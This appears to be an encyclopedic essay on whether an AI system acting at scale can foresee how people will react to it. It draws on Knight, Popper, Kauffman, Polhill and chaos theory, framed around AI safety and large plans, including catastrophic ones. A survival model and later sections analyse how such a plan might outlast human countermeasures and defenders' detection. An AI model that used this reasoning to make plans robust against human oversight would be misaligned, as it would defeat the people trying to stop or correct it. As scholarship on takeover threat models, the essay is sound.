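# Can an AI system foresee how the world will react to it? Unforeseeable novelty and the limits of planning

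## What it means for an AI system to foresee its own impact

When an AI system acts on a large scale, people respond by devising countermeasures, founding institutions, and occasionally doing something nobody has done before. Whether the system could foresee these responses matters to AI safety because any long plan, including one that would end in catastrophe, has to work despite them. Some argue that nobody can foresee real novelty, so a system with large plans must rely on adapting quickly. Others argue that rough foresight is enough. A middle view is that a planner can prepare for reactions it cannot list in advance.

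Take a harmless case, invented for illustration. A large retailer hands its purchasing to an automated buying agent, which compares offers from thousands of suppliers and moves orders within minutes. Soon it accounts for enough of the trade that others take notice. Suppliers raise their prices on the goods it buys in bulk. A regulator writes a rule about automated purchasing. And some sellers invent an arrangement without precedent, a way of dealing with buying agents that had no name until they tried it. (The example has to leave the arrangement blank. Anyone who could describe it in advance would already have it on a list.)

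### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

The price rise is the easy case because the agent has records of what happened to prices when large buyers entered other markets. From these it knows the range of likely increases and roughly how often each occurred. This is *risk*, meaning that the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The modern use of the word goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which pointed out that a business can cope well with risk even when it can't predict any single event. In one of the book's examples, a champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the maker books the loss as an ordinary cost. Some of these probabilities come from calculation, as with a perfect die, and others from statistics, as with fire insurance. The agent's price forecasts are statistical,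 so their accuracy depends on how closely this market resembles the earlier ones.

The regulator's rule is harder for the agent to predict. The agent knows that regulators write rules, and it can list what this one might contain: a duty to disclose, a limit on order size, a human signature above some amount, or an outright ban. But it has no set of comparable cases in which to count how often each came about. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, uncertainty to which nobody can give a well-founded probability. Knight's own example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works, when too few similar decisions exist to support a count. He will still put a number on his confidence and act on it, but the number is a probability only in form. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) illustrates the difference with roulette. A player at a fair wheel knows the odds and so faces risk, while a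 player in front of ten doors, each leading to a wheel with different odds, does not know which game he is about to play.

The sellers' invention is not on the agent's list at all. This condition is called unawareness, and Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. *Ambiguity and awareness*, by Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, models an agent that holds several probability distributions at once because it cannot settle on one. The agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule when it receives ordinary information, but when it becomes aware of something new, the set of states that the distributions cover grows. If a draft of the regulator's rule leaks, for example, the buying agent can shift weight from one entry on its list to another. The first report of the sellers' invention adds an entry, which the agent could not have done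 by reweighting the old list.

A *novelty* is a reaction of a kind that was not on the agent's list when it made its plan. Whether a reaction is a novelty therefore depends on the agent and the time. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) similarly uses an informal definition of novelty as whatever is unknown to something at a given time. The sellers may have discussed their arrangement for months, in which case it was not a novelty to them. Calling a reaction unforeseeable can thus mean that this particular agent had no way of listing it, or that no agent could have, however capable. Only the second claim would set a limit in principle, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

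Writers use the word "Knightian" both when probabilities are unknown and when the possible outcomes themselves are unknown. Raginsky and Nedić (2013), in *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, use it to mean that no probabilistic description of the environment is available. The "Knightian" test questions in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) include whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035, where the possible answers are known and only a base rate is missing. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, use the word for unknown unknowns, and *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) ties it to innovation that breaks existing classifications. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) treats "Knightian uncertainty", "second-order uncertainty"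 and "unknown unknowns" as synonyms. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect several more terms, including "unforeseen contingencies", "unknowledge" and "bolts from the blue".

Knight's book gives some support to both usages. In the chapter on how businesses meet uncertainty, Knight adds, almost as an afterthought, a class of events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly blame them on bad judgment. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, go further and argue that missing categories were his main concern. On their reading, a manufacturer estimates first what might happen and then how likely it is, and the first estimate is the difficult one.

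The economist Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as a sceptic, rejected Knight's distinction because, he argued, we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to "every conceivable event". His objection is serious in the case of the regulator's rule, but much weaker in the case of the sellers' arrangement, which the buying agent had not conceived of. Because this difference matters, "Knightian uncertainty" will mean missing probabilities in what follows, and "unawareness" will mean missing outcomes.

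### Shifts that a system brings about itself

All three reactions are *induced shifts*: changes in the world that the system's own actions cause and that alter the conditions under which it must keep acting. A failed harvest would also raise the buying agent's costs, but it isn't an induced shift because the agent didn't cause it. The term is adapted from machine learning, where *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a collision alarm that works well causes such a shift because drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the shift is an ordinary one because the predictor didn't cause the snow. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists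 self-caused shifts as one of two main challenges that changing data pose for alignment. This report uses the broader term "induced shift" because a new law or institution changes much more than a system's input data.

A system can meet an induced shift in two ways. *Anticipation* means predicting the shift before acting and building the prediction into the plan, as when the buying agent spreads its orders because it expects bulk purchases to push up prices. Knight noticed that the planner must infer both what would have happened without its interference and what difference its action will make. *Adaptation* means learning of the change after it has happened and altering behaviour in time. Readjustment takes time, which is why Knight thought animals benefit from seeing things coming. He added that the situation keeps changing while the learner is learning about it.

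A system can learn by trial and error to exploit its own influence on the world without being asked to predict that influence or explicitly forecasting it. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner had to predict two random quantities, and a deliberately wrong prediction of one made the other easier to predict in the next round. Under ordinary training, learners did not use this trick. When the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the better-performing learners over the worse ones, the learners could come to use it, even though it required a wrong prediction. But the learners in this test encountered the same effect repeatedly, and a plan for a new situation that arises only once cannot rely on such repetition.

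Raginsky and Nedić study a purer form of adaptation. Their agent learns the loss from each choice only after making it, and they compare its performance with that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Over many rounds, the average gap shrinks towards zero, and the agent needs no probabilities. However, their model assumes that the sequence of losses is fixed in advance, so the environment does not react to the agent, and an induced shift violates this assumption.

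An AI system can anticipate a reaction by making a *coarse prediction*, which gives only the reaction's kind, direction or rough size. The buying agent might predict that sellers will recover some of their lost margin within a year, without knowing how. Omissive predictability is a weaker kind of foresight, in which one can predict only that some outcome will not happen. Knight argued similarly that a producer who sells to many people can foresee their combined wants better than any one customer can foresee his own, because individual variations cancel out. He held that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common feature.

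Novelty is hard to define as a reaction missing from the list of possibilities, because whether a reaction is on the list depends on how specific the entries are. The entry "sellers find a way to charge more" covered the unprecedented arrangement from the start, but no entry described what the sellers would do. Much of the dispute is about how specific the entries need to be for a plan.

### The argument, premise by premise

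The case for depending on adaptation runs as follows.

1. Acting at scale changes the world in which the system must go on acting.
2. Some of these changes are new in kind.
3. No agent can foresee what is new in kind.
4. A plan survives a change only if the system foresaw the change or adapts to it in time.
5. Therefore the success of a large plan depends on fast adaptation.

Both sides accept premise 1. Those who believe in unforeseeable novelty also defend the other premises, and rely most on premise 3. Lehman and colleagues argue that unknown unknowns escape prediction by definition, and Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that novelty comes from human thought, which they contrast with a largely backward-looking AI. Those who trust coarse foresight respond that premise 3 depends on what "foresee" means. They can accept the premise if it means predicting the details, since they deny that plans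 need details, but they think the premise is false if it means predicting enough to act on.

They also dispute premise 4, as do those who hold the middle position, that some reactions will be missing from every list. A plan can survive a change that nobody foresaw or adapted to, either because the change doesn't affect it or because the planner left enough slack to absorb the effects. Lehman and colleagues give a biological example, though they use it for another purpose. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes of North America in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and met conditions far outside their evolutionary experience. The first arrivals had foreseen nothing and had no time to evolve, but they thrived because the traits they already had happened to suit the new conditions.

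Evolution is also awkward evidence for the conclusion. Lehman and colleagues contrast a strategy they call "anticipate-and-train", in which engineers imagine future problems and train one policy on them, with "diversify-and-filter", in which many different approaches are tried in the world and most fail. The second strategy copes with surprises because it can tolerate those failures. A single plan is only one attempt, so if it relies on adaptation, the plan itself has to change before a surprise makes it fail.

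The inference also has a gap. Premise 2 is that *some* changes are new in kind, but the conclusion follows only if these changes are numerous and harmful enough to decide whether the plan succeeds. Every premise would hold if one step in a thousand brought a surprise, but that surprise would matter very little.

### A simple model of survival

How much is enough? The following model is this reference's own illustration and comes from no source. A plan has *n* steps. At each step there is a chance *q* that the world reacts in a way that is new in kind. A share *f* of such reactions would wreck the plan if the system did nothing about them. The system adapts in time with probability *r*. A given step therefore ruins the plan with probability *q f* (1 − *r*), and the whole plan survives with probability

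(1 − *q f* (1 − *r*))ⁿ.

The formula leaves out reactions of known kinds, on the generous assumption that the system has already planned for them. For example, a plan might have 50 steps, with a 6% chance of a new kind of reaction at each. The 6% is illustrative and not based on data.

| Share of novel reactions that would wreck the plan (*f*) | Chance of adapting in time (*r*) | Plan survives |
|---|---|---|
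| 1 | 0 | about 5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | about 74% |
| 1 | 0.8 | about 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | about 94% |

If every novelty is fatal and the system cannot adapt, the plan is nearly hopeless, even though each step looks safe enough. Premise 4 relies on this picture, in which only a high *r* can rescue the plan. But cutting *f* to a tenth helps more than an 80% chance of adapting, and the system can do that without foreseeing any novelty in detail. It needs a plan that survives most surprises, and coarse foresight may be enough to design one.

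The positions differ over how large *q* and *f* are, and therefore how high *r* must be. Believers in unforeseeable novelty expect *q* to be substantial for anything done at scale and *f* to be high, since people who oppose a plan will look for the reaction that stops it. If they are right, a long plan needs an *r* close to 1. Defenders of coarse foresight expect *f* to be low, in which case a plan has a fair chance even if the system adapts slowly and *r* is small. On the middle view, a planner can lower *f* by keeping reserves and avoiding irreversible steps, though this slows the plan, and might estimate *q* from how often surprises have occurred before. The plan's length also matters. With *f* at 1 and *r* at 0, a ten-step plan would survive about 54% of the time.

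The model wrongly treats reactions to a large actor as independent from step to step, which could change the answer a good deal. If either every step met a novel reaction or none did, the chance per step would still be 6%, but the plan with *f* at 1 and *r* at 0 would survive 94% of the time instead of 5%, because one failure ends the plan and further failures make no difference. Dependence can also work against the plan. A seller whose invention succeeds will have imitators, which raises *q* for every later step, and a system that could adapt to one surprise may fail when four arrive in the same week, which lowers *r*. Lenders made a similar mistake before the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 when they assumed, as Lehman and colleagues recall, that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated.

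## The case that new kinds of reaction cannot be foreseen

The premise that no agent can foresee what is new in kind is older than AI. Philosophers have used it against theories of history, economists against the use of probability in business, and biologists against the idea that anyone could calculate the course of evolution from laws. Some of their arguments, if sound, would limit any predictor, while others would limit only predictors that learn from past data, and a few apply only to today's AI.

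### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version in the preface to the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. "Historicism" was his name for the view that social science should aim to predict the course of history. His argument is short:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
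3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, so far as it depends on the growth of knowledge.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper thought convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A forecaster who could state tomorrow's discovery, together with the grounds for believing it, would already have made it. Similarly, suppose that in June the sellers will invent a new way of dealing with the automated buying agent. If the agent could describe that method in March, it would have invented the method before they did.

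Popper also claimed to have a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it would reach the answer only after the event had happened. He held that the proof covers machines of any complexity and even groups of interacting predictors. In his view, then, the limit is not a human weakness, and a faster computer would not overcome it.

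Alasdair MacIntyre made the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and saying what it is amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, not just difficult. He added that people may be able to explain afterwards what nobody could have predicted. Historical cases therefore need caution, since an innovation that is easy to explain will look as if somebody should have foreseen it.

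The usual reply is that a prediction can be useful without describing the new idea. Without inventing the wheel, MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have predicted that somebody would soon find an easier way to move heavy loads. That would have been enough for anyone whose plans depended on porters' wages. MacIntyre's argument rules out predicting the content of an idea, but not predicting that some idea will come or what effects it will have.

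People have made predictions of this kind and relied on them. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Its members could not have described the watch that John Harrison built to solve the problem about half a century later, but they knew what a solution would do for navigation. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. He later lengthened the period to two years, and chip makers planned around the trend for decades without knowing which inventions would sustain it.

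The philosopher Peter Urbach concluded in a 1978 paper that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. Nicholas Rescher took a middle position in *Predicting the Future* (1998). He agreed with Popper that nobody can foresee the substance of future discoveries, but allowed for more general predictions about science.

Popper conceded that his argument does not refute every social prediction, and that economists may still predict what will follow under stated conditions. He also thought that scientific laws, natural or social, let us rule out certain events without telling us which of the remaining ones will happen. Somebody who trusts coarse foresight could accept all of this, because a plan may only need to rule out certain events.

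I think the reply succeeds against the claim that novelty makes all foresight impossible, but it works less well when the right preparation depends on the details of the reaction. Parliament knew what a longitude method would do because Parliament had set the problem. A planner who expects opposition likewise knows that the opponents want to stop the plan, but predicting that somebody will find a way to stop it is of little use unless the planner can also predict which step is in danger. In other cases, knowing the general effect of a reaction is enough to prepare for it. If sellers will recover some of their margin by one means or another, the buying agent can set money aside without knowing which means they will use.

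Popper's argument has another gap, which matters more for AI than it did for historians. The "we" who will know something only tomorrow are people whose knowledge grows together, but a predictor may already know what somebody else has yet to discover. A chess engine that has found the flaw in a popular opening can predict that strong players will eventually find it too and stop playing the opening. A very capable AI system might be similarly ahead of some human inventors. Popper's proof does not exclude this, because it concerns a predictor's own future results. The argument therefore covers only those reactions that would be new to the AI as well, and we cannot work out by logic alone how many of these there are.

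### Lists that nobody can complete

A planner who doesn't care about the content of new ideas still needs a set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle argued that probability presupposes a complete list. Probabilities must add up to one, so a forecaster who gives 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible responses has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that there is no fourth. If she then thinks of a fourth, she has to lower the other probabilities to make room for it, although she has learned nothing that counts against those responses. Shackle thought that people in business and politics make up possibilities as they go along, so the list is never complete. He called this condition "unknowledge", one of the terms that Faulkner and colleagues collect.

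Shackle proposed replacing probability with *potential surprise*, the degree of surprise that a decision-maker expects to feel if an outcome occurs. An outcome that seems perfectly possible has a potential surprise of zero, and any number of rival outcomes can have zero at once. This suits a growing list of outcomes, because a planner can add a new one without changing the values of the others. But potential surprise doesn't measure how often to expect each outcome, so she can't use it to calculate averages. She also can't assign a degree of surprise to an outcome that nobody has thought of.

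The obvious repair is to add an entry for "something else". Shackle knew of this and called it the residual hypothesis. His objection was that nobody has grounds for putting a figure on an entry with no description. (Whether a planner can nevertheless make use of such an entry is a question for the middle position.)

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues make the stronger claim that no procedure could complete the list, even in principle. Their standard example is a screwdriver. It drives screws, but it can also open paint tins, wedge doors, scrape putty and, tied to a pole, spear fish. They argue, roughly, that the number of uses is indefinite because each use depends on what else is at hand and what somebody wants. The uses also have no natural order, so no rule leads from opening tins to spearing fish as adding one leads from six to seven. Without such a rule, no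 algorithm can generate all the uses, so there is no complete set over which to define probabilities.

Kauffman thinks evolution works this way too. The swim bladder, which lets a fish hold its depth, seems to have developed from the lungs of early fish, and he doubts that anyone who had studied only those lungs could have named this later function. He calls such possibilities "unprestatable", meaning that nobody can say beforehand what they are, let alone which will occur.

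*The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, which links Knightian uncertainty to innovation, adopts this idea and sorts novelty into types. *Variation* is a new value of a variable already in the model, such as a record price rise. *Innovation* adds a new type of thing or a new relationship to the model, such as a new kind of intermediary between buyer and seller. *Emergence* is a change that the existing theory cannot explain, so the observer needs a different one. The paper's example is the orderly movement of skaters around a roller rink, which a theory of perfectly efficient rational choice cannot explain.

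The paper uses a formal model of such systems to derive that an observer inside one can never have beliefs that fully match the truth about it, and that observers can "agree to disagree". Robert Aumann had proved in 1976 that this cannot happen between rational agents who start from the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions. The paper's results apply to every observer inside the system, human or artificial, but they depend on the system continuing to produce emergence, and they don't include an estimate of how often it does. A plan can still succeed if some of the planner's beliefs are false, as long as it doesn't depend on them.

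One objection to Kauffman's claim is that whether the uses of a screwdriver can be listed depends on how they are described. Whatever somebody does with a screwdriver, it moves through space and presses on what it touches. A list of all such movements, up to some fixed precision and duration, is finite, and it includes the movements of a screwdriver used as a fish spear, though it doesn't label them that way. Physics also lets us rule out some uses, such as heating a house, without listing the rest. Kauffman could answer that a list of movements is useless because nobody could tell from it which ones matter. That seems fair to me, but it changes the question to whether an enormous finite list helps anyone predict, and there is a precise study of that.

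### A search through every possible rule

Gary Polhill and colleagues (2021), who work on computer models of many interacting agents, asked whether complexity makes prediction impossible for any algorithm or only very laborious. They imagine that somebody has kept some observations of a system but lost its rules. That person goes through every rule the system could have had, discards those that contradict the observations, and compares what the remaining rules predict. Polhill and colleagues define four grades of predictability by how much those predictions agree. The buying agent's versions of these grades below are invented for illustration.

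| Grade | What the surviving models predict | For the buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invariable predictability | All predict the same state | Every model that fits the records has prices rising by 4% |
| Omissive predictability | At least one state appears in no prediction | No model has prices falling |
| Asymmetric unpredictability | Every state appears, but some in more models than others | Most models have prices rising, some have them falling |
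| Symmetric unpredictability | Every state appears in equally many models | Every change in price, up or down, has equal support |

Polhill and colleagues call a prediction useful if it bears on a state that somebody wants to bring about or avoid. By this standard, only symmetric unpredictability is certain to be useless. Omissive predictability is useless when nobody cares about the excluded states, but it can be enough by itself when it excludes an extremely undesirable state. It matters for large plans because a planner who could exclude every reaction that would ruin the plan would not need to know which of the others would occur.

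Their first system is a cellular automaton, in this case a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, every cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Matthew Cook proved that one of them, rule 110, is complex enough to carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Stephen Wolfram, who numbered and classified these rules, claimed that the only way to predict the most complex automata is to run them.

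The researchers generated data with rule 110 and then tested all 256 rules against two consecutive snapshots of the row. They varied the width of the second snapshot from 1 to 40 cells, with 100 runs at each width. At around 20 cells, most runs eliminated every rule except the correct one. No run did so with eight cells or fewer, and with 30 or more the search rarely left more than two candidates. Anyone who has recovered the rule can predict the row with a simulation that finishes before the row itself changes, which is consistent with Wolfram's claim.

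The figure of 20 has a simple explanation. Each observed cell reveals what the rule does with one pattern, so the search succeeds once all eight patterns have turned up. If the patterns came up independently and equally often, an observer would need on average

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 21.7 cells,

with a slightly better than even chance of having seen all eight by the twentieth. (This is only approximate, because the patterns of neighbouring cells overlap.) The complexity of the behaviour that rule 110 produces doesn't enter into the calculation. What matters is whether each pattern occurs in the data.

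In larger systems the search quickly becomes infeasible. If a cell on a two-dimensional grid responds to itself and its eight neighbours, there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible rules, and no computer could test them all. Even when the rule is known, if the cells update one after another in an unknown order, ten cells over ten ticks allow about 4 × 10⁶⁵ orders. Polhill and colleagues then considered several Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) sharing one tape and acting in an order that no algorithm can reproduce. Exact prediction is impossible there, but they argue that omissive predictability remains, because the past of a complex system rules out some of its futures. All these searches are finite, so the obstacle is still a shortage of computing power, and a more powerful predictor that found ways to narrow the search would get further.

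Polhill and colleagues borrow the word "wicked" from planning theory for systems that are complex, have many different kinds of parts, and create new kinds of state through their own workings. For such a system, they suppose that the future tape will be written in symbols that appear in none of the snapshots. The observations can then eliminate a rule only because of how it treats the old symbols, so any rule about the new ones fits the data.

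Suppose, in another invented example, that a cell can also take the value 2, but that no 2 has ever appeared. Three cells can then form 27 patterns, only eight of which consist of 0s and 1s. An observer may have seen those eight a million times and know exactly what follows each, but the other 19 remain untested. There are 3¹⁹ ways to assign outcomes to them, so more than a billion rules fit the whole record equally well. If somebody now sets one cell to 2, exactly a third of these rules give a 0 for the cell next to it, a third give a 1 and a third give a 2. This is symmetric unpredictability, and more snapshots containing only 0s and 1s will never reduce it. More computing power wouldn't help either, because a computer could check all the rules in a short time and still have no reason to prefer one of them.

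Polhill and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to prediction is missing data, not computability, so even a fully deterministic system can be unpredictable. They found that disputes about how to describe a system, or which data to trust, only lengthen the search, whereas novelty makes even a completed search worthless. They compare the problem to searching the works of Shakespeare for information about smartphones.

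This is the most careful argument for unforeseeable novelty, but its extreme result requires a future that contains *only* new symbols. In the row of cells, a single 2 can affect only its immediate neighbours in one tick, so a cell fifty places away stays predictable for the next 49 ticks. I expect most human reactions to resemble this milder case. The sellers' arrangement would be new, but it would still involve money, contracts and people who want to be paid. Similarly, Shakespeare wrote long before smartphones, but the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* depends on a message that fails to arrive in time, which is still a familiar problem. How much of the old world survives in the new one is an empirical question, and the answer will vary from case to case.

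How far ahead anyone can foresee may also vary over time. Devereaux (2019), in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability*, argues that as technological cycles get shorter, so does the distance to the "uncertainty horizon", beyond which nobody can say what the world will be like. An AI system that sped up technical change by acting at scale would bring its own horizon closer in years, but not necessarily in steps of its plan. If the system carries out its plan ten times as fast, and the world produces novelties ten times as fast, the system meets as many novelties per step as before.

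### Whether the limit belongs to AI or to every predictor

Several recent authors apply these ideas directly to AI. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, discuss entrepreneurs who use AI tools to make decisions. They divide Knightian uncertainty into four connected problems, which the buying agent can illustrate:

- *Actor ignorance*: the agent lacks facts that bear on its decision, such as what the sellers have been discussing.
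- *Practical indeterminism*: what the sellers do depends on circumstances that no calculation available to the agent could settle.
- *Agentic novelty*: the sellers create an option that did not exist before.
- *Competitive recursion*: rival buyers respond to the agent, the agent responds to them, and each response changes the situation for the next.

Only agentic novelty fits the earlier definition of novelty. Better records may remedy actor ignorance, and competitive recursion is a separate problem in which agents try to predict each other.

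Townsend and his co-authors trace the limits of AI to areas of "computational irreducibility", where the outcome of a process can be found only by working through its steps. But the cellular automaton rule 110 is a standard example of a system believed to be irreducible, and a predictor with the rule and a fast computer can still work out its later states before it reaches them. Irreducibility prevents prediction when the predictor has no accurate copy of the system, or can't run the copy faster than the system itself. At present, both conditions hold for human society, whether the forecaster is a person or a machine.

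In an earlier paper, *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, three of the same authors, Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), argue that statistics describes what is actual, whereas Knight's true uncertainty concerns what is possible or impossible. On their reading, Knight combined the limits of people's knowledge and beliefs with a "real indeterminism" in the world. They also quote Alvarez and Barney, two other scholars of entrepreneurship, on opportunities that entrepreneurs form by their own actions. Information about such opportunities "does not yet exist", so nobody can collect or analyse it. This is the same problem as that of the missing symbols, and it applies to people and machines alike.

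If uncertainty includes both human ignorance and an open future, AI might reduce the ignorance without making the future any less open. Defining Knightian uncertainty as what "people" cannot know therefore becomes unclear once some predictors aren't people. Townsend and his co-authors used the concept to mark the limits of AI. In a published response, *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) instead treat AI as a reason to revise the concept.

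Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, are more optimistic about what AI can do in practice. They argue that it can support people who face deep uncertainty by scanning the environment, modelling scenarios and combining known elements into unfamiliar alternatives. Their commentary offers a framework and doesn't measure how much AI helps. Still, a system that proposes many unfamiliar arrangements will sometimes hit on one that the sellers later adopt, so that arrangement won't be new to the system. Proposing more arrangements lengthens the list of foreseen possibilities, even if nobody can complete it.

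In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws on the old debate about central planning to describe the limits of AI. He argues that neither AI nor any human being could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data rather than to randomness. According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, a summary of his paper in The Regulatory Review, he relies on a 1964 essay in which Friedrich Hayek claimed that prediction in a sufficiently complex system is an "actual impossibility".

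Sunstein's main evidence is a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict outcomes for families with unmarried parents. According to the summary, the models did "only slightly better" than chance, despite unusually rich data. When Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who organised the contest, published the results in 2020, they instead compared the entries with a simple statistical model that used a handful of variables, and the best entries were only slightly better. Both comparisons suggest that the outcomes were hard to predict, but they concern individual lives. A system that acts on a whole market usually needs to predict how many people will react in some way, which can be much easier than predicting what any one of them will do.

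Obama's victory and Swift's fame are also poor examples of novelty. Everyone knew in 2006 that senators sometimes become president, and in 2005 that singers sometimes become famous. The difficulty was estimating the probabilities of these outcomes. This fits the definition in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, where people can imagine the uncertain outcomes but don't know their probabilities. So Sunstein gives reasons to think that an AI system would misjudge the odds of known outcomes, but his examples have little bearing on whether it would fail to consider an outcome at all.

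Sunstein and Polhill are concerned with different kinds of missing data. Much of what decided the 2008 election was already present in 2006, but it was scattered among millions of people and nobody had gathered it. Sunstein concedes that an AI with complete knowledge of the world could perhaps foresee very complex events. Polhill's problem involves symbols that have never been used, so there are no observations of them to gather. Far better access to information would therefore help an AI system with Sunstein's problem, but perhaps very little with Polhill's.

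He also concedes that AI may sometimes be able to tell that an outcome is impossible, which is a form of omissive predictability. With rich enough data, it might also give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome, although he thinks some of these ranges will never narrow by much. A year later, in *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) still held that AI makes better judgments than people in important ways but will not always predict accurately. He argues that AI fails at prediction for the same reason central planners did, not because of anything specific to AI.

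Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, claim a difference in kind between AI and people. They separate what is unpredictable from what is unprestatable, meaning that nobody could describe the possibilities beforehand. They hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable, whereas the evolution of living things and some human art are both. If they are right, human defenders have an advantage, because people could respond to an AI system with moves nobody could have described beforehand, while somebody could in principle have described the whole range of the system's own moves. MacIntyre's argument that describing an invention is the same as inventing it would make the advantage larger, because a system that cannot invent could not foresee what people will invent.

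I doubt that this difference holds up. A language model's output is a sequence drawn from a fixed set of symbols, which is one reason to think that its possibilities can be stated in advance. But a typed novel is also such a sequence, so the same reasoning would mean that its possibilities can be stated in advance too. If the test is instead whether anyone could have picked out the meaningful sequences beforehand, then the claim about AI needs evidence that its outputs never surprise us in that way, and such evidence would cover only the systems examined.

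The other arguments apply to human defenders as much as to AI. Popper's applies to any scientific predictor, Kauffman's to anyone who tries to write the list, and Polhill's to anyone who has to learn the rules from past observations. Defenders therefore can't foresee an AI system's new moves either, and they may even be worse off. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that a less intelligent agent cannot predict every step a more intelligent one will take towards a goal, although it may be able to predict the overall outcome. The paper suggests, as a rough rule, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence. By that rule, people would find a more capable system more surprising than it would find them.

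The defenders may have an advantage because they move second. They don't have to foresee an action, only notice it in time. The people who are about to react may also already have the information that the planner lacks, as when sellers discuss an arrangement for months before they try it. Polhill and colleagues suggest that modellers ask the people involved what future states might look like, to obtain data that no record contains. An AI system could do the same with suppliers who have nothing to hide, but people who intend to stop its plan have good reason to keep quiet. The defenders lose their advantage if they don't notice the action, or if they notice it only after an irreversible step.

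### Why adaptation is supposed to be all that is left

People who hold this position conclude that a planner has to deal with novelty after it arrives. Popper drew this conclusion for governments and recommended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small changes whose effects reformers can trace and, if necessary, undo. Polhill and colleagues propose using a model of the present system to detect when the old rules no longer hold. The model can't describe the new situation, but its users can see when the world starts to depart from it. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* adds that random or heuristic search can produce as much knowledge as logical search when the possibilities keep growing. Townsend, Hunt and Rady expect methods that generalise from past cases to go "only so far".

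The argument implies that the success of an AI system with large ambitions depends on how quickly it notices a new kind of reaction and changes its plan. Popper's form of adaptation does not need much speed, because each step is small and the reformer can reverse it. But an ambitious plan may include a large step that nobody can reverse. The system would then have to get that step right the first time, and learning quickly afterwards would not help.

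## The case that coarse foresight is enough

People who trust coarse foresight claim that the world's broad features are often predictable even where its details are not, and that plans need only the broad features. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other. A farmer can use climate records to estimate how much rain will fall next July, which is enough to decide what to plant, but he can't use them to predict which week will be dry enough to cut hay.

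### What stays predictable in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that no intelligence could predict the system in detail for long. The standard example in the debate about AI is pinball, which AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses alongside tic-tac-toe and chess. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess they fall well short of the best possible play, and computers have beaten the strongest humans since 1997. But no player, however intelligent, could plan a pinball shot through more than a few bounces.

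A simplified table shows why. Three round discs, each 2 cm in radius, stand 5 cm apart, and the ball travels between them without friction. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it meets the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the error widens on the way to the next disc. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows after 12 bounces to

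5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm.

That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

Better instruments help prediction surprisingly little. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about three bounces before the error reaches 2 cm. Measuring a million times more precisely extends this to about twelve bounces. Heninger and Johnson conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. They consider an agent with unlimited computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics, so their conclusion covers any AI system anyone could build.

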